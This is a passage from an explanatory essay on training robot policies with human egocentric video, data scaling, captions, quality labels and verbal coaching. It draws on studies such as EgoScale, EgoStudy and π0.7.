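Robot recordings are expensive, because somebody usually has to steer the robot. Researchers therefore also use first-person video of people working with their hands, often with software that tracks the hands' positions. In *EgoScale* (2026), the error in predicting people's movements fell very regularly as the amount of video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and performance on real robots improved too. *HumanScale* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to robot movements, using 100 to 5,000 hours of human video:

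L = a − b ln(D)

L is the error after further training on robot data, D is the number of hours, and a and b are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in hours lowers the error by the same amount. To repeat the improvement between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, a developer would need 400,000 hours. That may be feasible, since *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) mentions that the Dyna-2 project used a million hours. *Open-HumanWAM* also notes that in HumanScale, human video could prepare a robot better than the same number of hours of robot recordings. That is good evidence for treating different kinds of data as partly interchangeable.

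*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined which movements improve with more human video. The team trained a VLA and a video-based controller on between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video, keeping the robot data fixed.

| Change from 1% to 100% of the human video | VLA | Video-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot | down 20.2% | down 18.8% |
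| Error in wrist position, simulated kitchen | down 14.6% | down 9.6% |
| Success in the simulated kitchen | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

The rises in success are 13 and 14 more successes in 240 attempts, so either could easily be chance. The fall in wrist error is more convincing, but predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hand positions estimated from video are too inaccurate for such small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments once they touch something. Fine contact is therefore hard to learn from video as well as from text, as LeCun and Sutton would expect. However, EgoScale did improve skilled hand movements on real robots, with more than ten times as much human video.

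### How a task can guide perception

Levine's camera at the window records clouds and pedestrians without any indication of which matter. He told Patel that a robot has a purpose and that this is "a really great focusing factor". People who concentrate on a task can miss things in front of them. He also imagines someone who watches sports recordings for a year and only then learns that they will have to play tennis. They would have learned much more from the recordings if they had known beforehand. If he is right, a robot's task could do some of the selecting that writers do for a language model.

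The way VLAs learn makes this plausible. Their main loss measures errors in movement, so if two frames differ only in the curtains and require the same movement, representing the curtains doesn't reduce the loss, though it would help reduce a loss over pixels.

EgoStudy found that as the amount of human video grew, the VLA represented scenes with human hands and scenes with robot hands more similarly, but the video-based controller did not. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the controller had to predict pixels, which required it to represent what kind of hand was in view. But the two models also differed in size and pretraining, and the video-based controller still generally predicted robot movements more accurately.

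*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which Levine co-wrote, tests the tennis example more closely. People wore cameras and recorded 14 hours of themselves doing four tasks. Each task included something missing from the robot's own data, such as sorting eggs by colour when the robot had only packed them.

| Task and what was new in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
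|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The human video helped only when the model had already learned from a wide enough range of robot tasks, places and machines. Levine's argument predicts this, because a model that has learned to act should get more from watching. But the greater variety may have given the model better representations for reasons unrelated to having a task. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing robot pretraining with pretraining on equally varied video that contains no actions. The human video was also far from raw, as it included tracked hand positions and written descriptions of each step.

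A task can also narrow attention too much. If every recording made in a scene shows the same task, the instruction adds nothing to the prediction, so training does little to make the model use it. This probably explains why a controller picked up the soup instead of the butter. Writers choose what to include for readers with many purposes, while a robot learns to notice what mattered in the tasks it practised. A wider range of tasks should help, and there is some evidence that it does. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks made π0.7 much worse at new short tasks than removing a random 20% did. Levine himself says that the focus a task provides is not a complete solution.

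Robots also benefit from their own attempts. π0.7's training included recordings of earlier models at work, some of them specialised models that had improved through reinforcement learning. π0.7 matched those specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and did worse when Ai and colleagues trained it without the recordings. Silver and Sutton would expect such experience to help. But the robots did not start from experience alone, and Levine told Patel that learning from experience takes far too long without prior knowledge.

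### Adding words and labels to recordings

Developers can add some of the selection and explanation that recordings lack. Physical Intelligence had people divide π0.5's longer robot recordings into steps and describe each step. Yuan and colleagues kept roughly a tenth of about 18,000 hours of human video, cut it into complete actions, and had a vision-language model write a detailed caption for each. Models trained on these clips predicted robot movements better than models trained on uncut recordings. Detailed captions also worked better than two-word captions with only a verb and an object.

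*VLAFlow* (2026) describes models that learned to put robot movements into words as well as perform them. The models did worse when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that each movement had another movement's description. The benefit therefore depended on the words matching the movements, and didn't come merely from giving the models another task. This supports the view that verbal descriptions supply something recordings lack, though the experiment didn't compare descriptions with an equal amount of extra recording.

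Ai and colleagues argue that captions alone are not enough, because two recordings can fit the same description but differ greatly in quality. If half the recordings of "fold the shirt" are neat and half are sloppy, a model that has only the caption will learn a mixture of the two. They therefore labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When π0.7 acts, its prompt specifies fast, top-quality work with no mistakes.

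To test the labels, they trained eight models on laundry recordings, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though average quality fell. Without labels, adding worse recordings could make the model worse. This resembles Andreas's argument that a language model can learn from unreliable text if it represents who would write it. A score of 5 is also a human judgement, but it doesn't include reasons, so this benefit comes from labelling rather than explanation.

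Pictures can supply details that are hard to put into words. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grasp the handle, so a separate image model can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. These pictures also made π0.7 significantly better at folding laundry with a larger robot for which there were no laundry recordings. It folded a shirt successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time.

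People can also coach π0.7 through a new task by speaking. Ai and colleagues had no recordings of a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but a person could guide the robot with instructions such as "open the air fryer". They then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. This worked because π0.7 could already perform most of the movements, so the instructions only had to specify their order. On new tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, π0.7 generally succeeds 60% to 80% of the time, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that having so much training data makes it hard to tell which tasks are really new.
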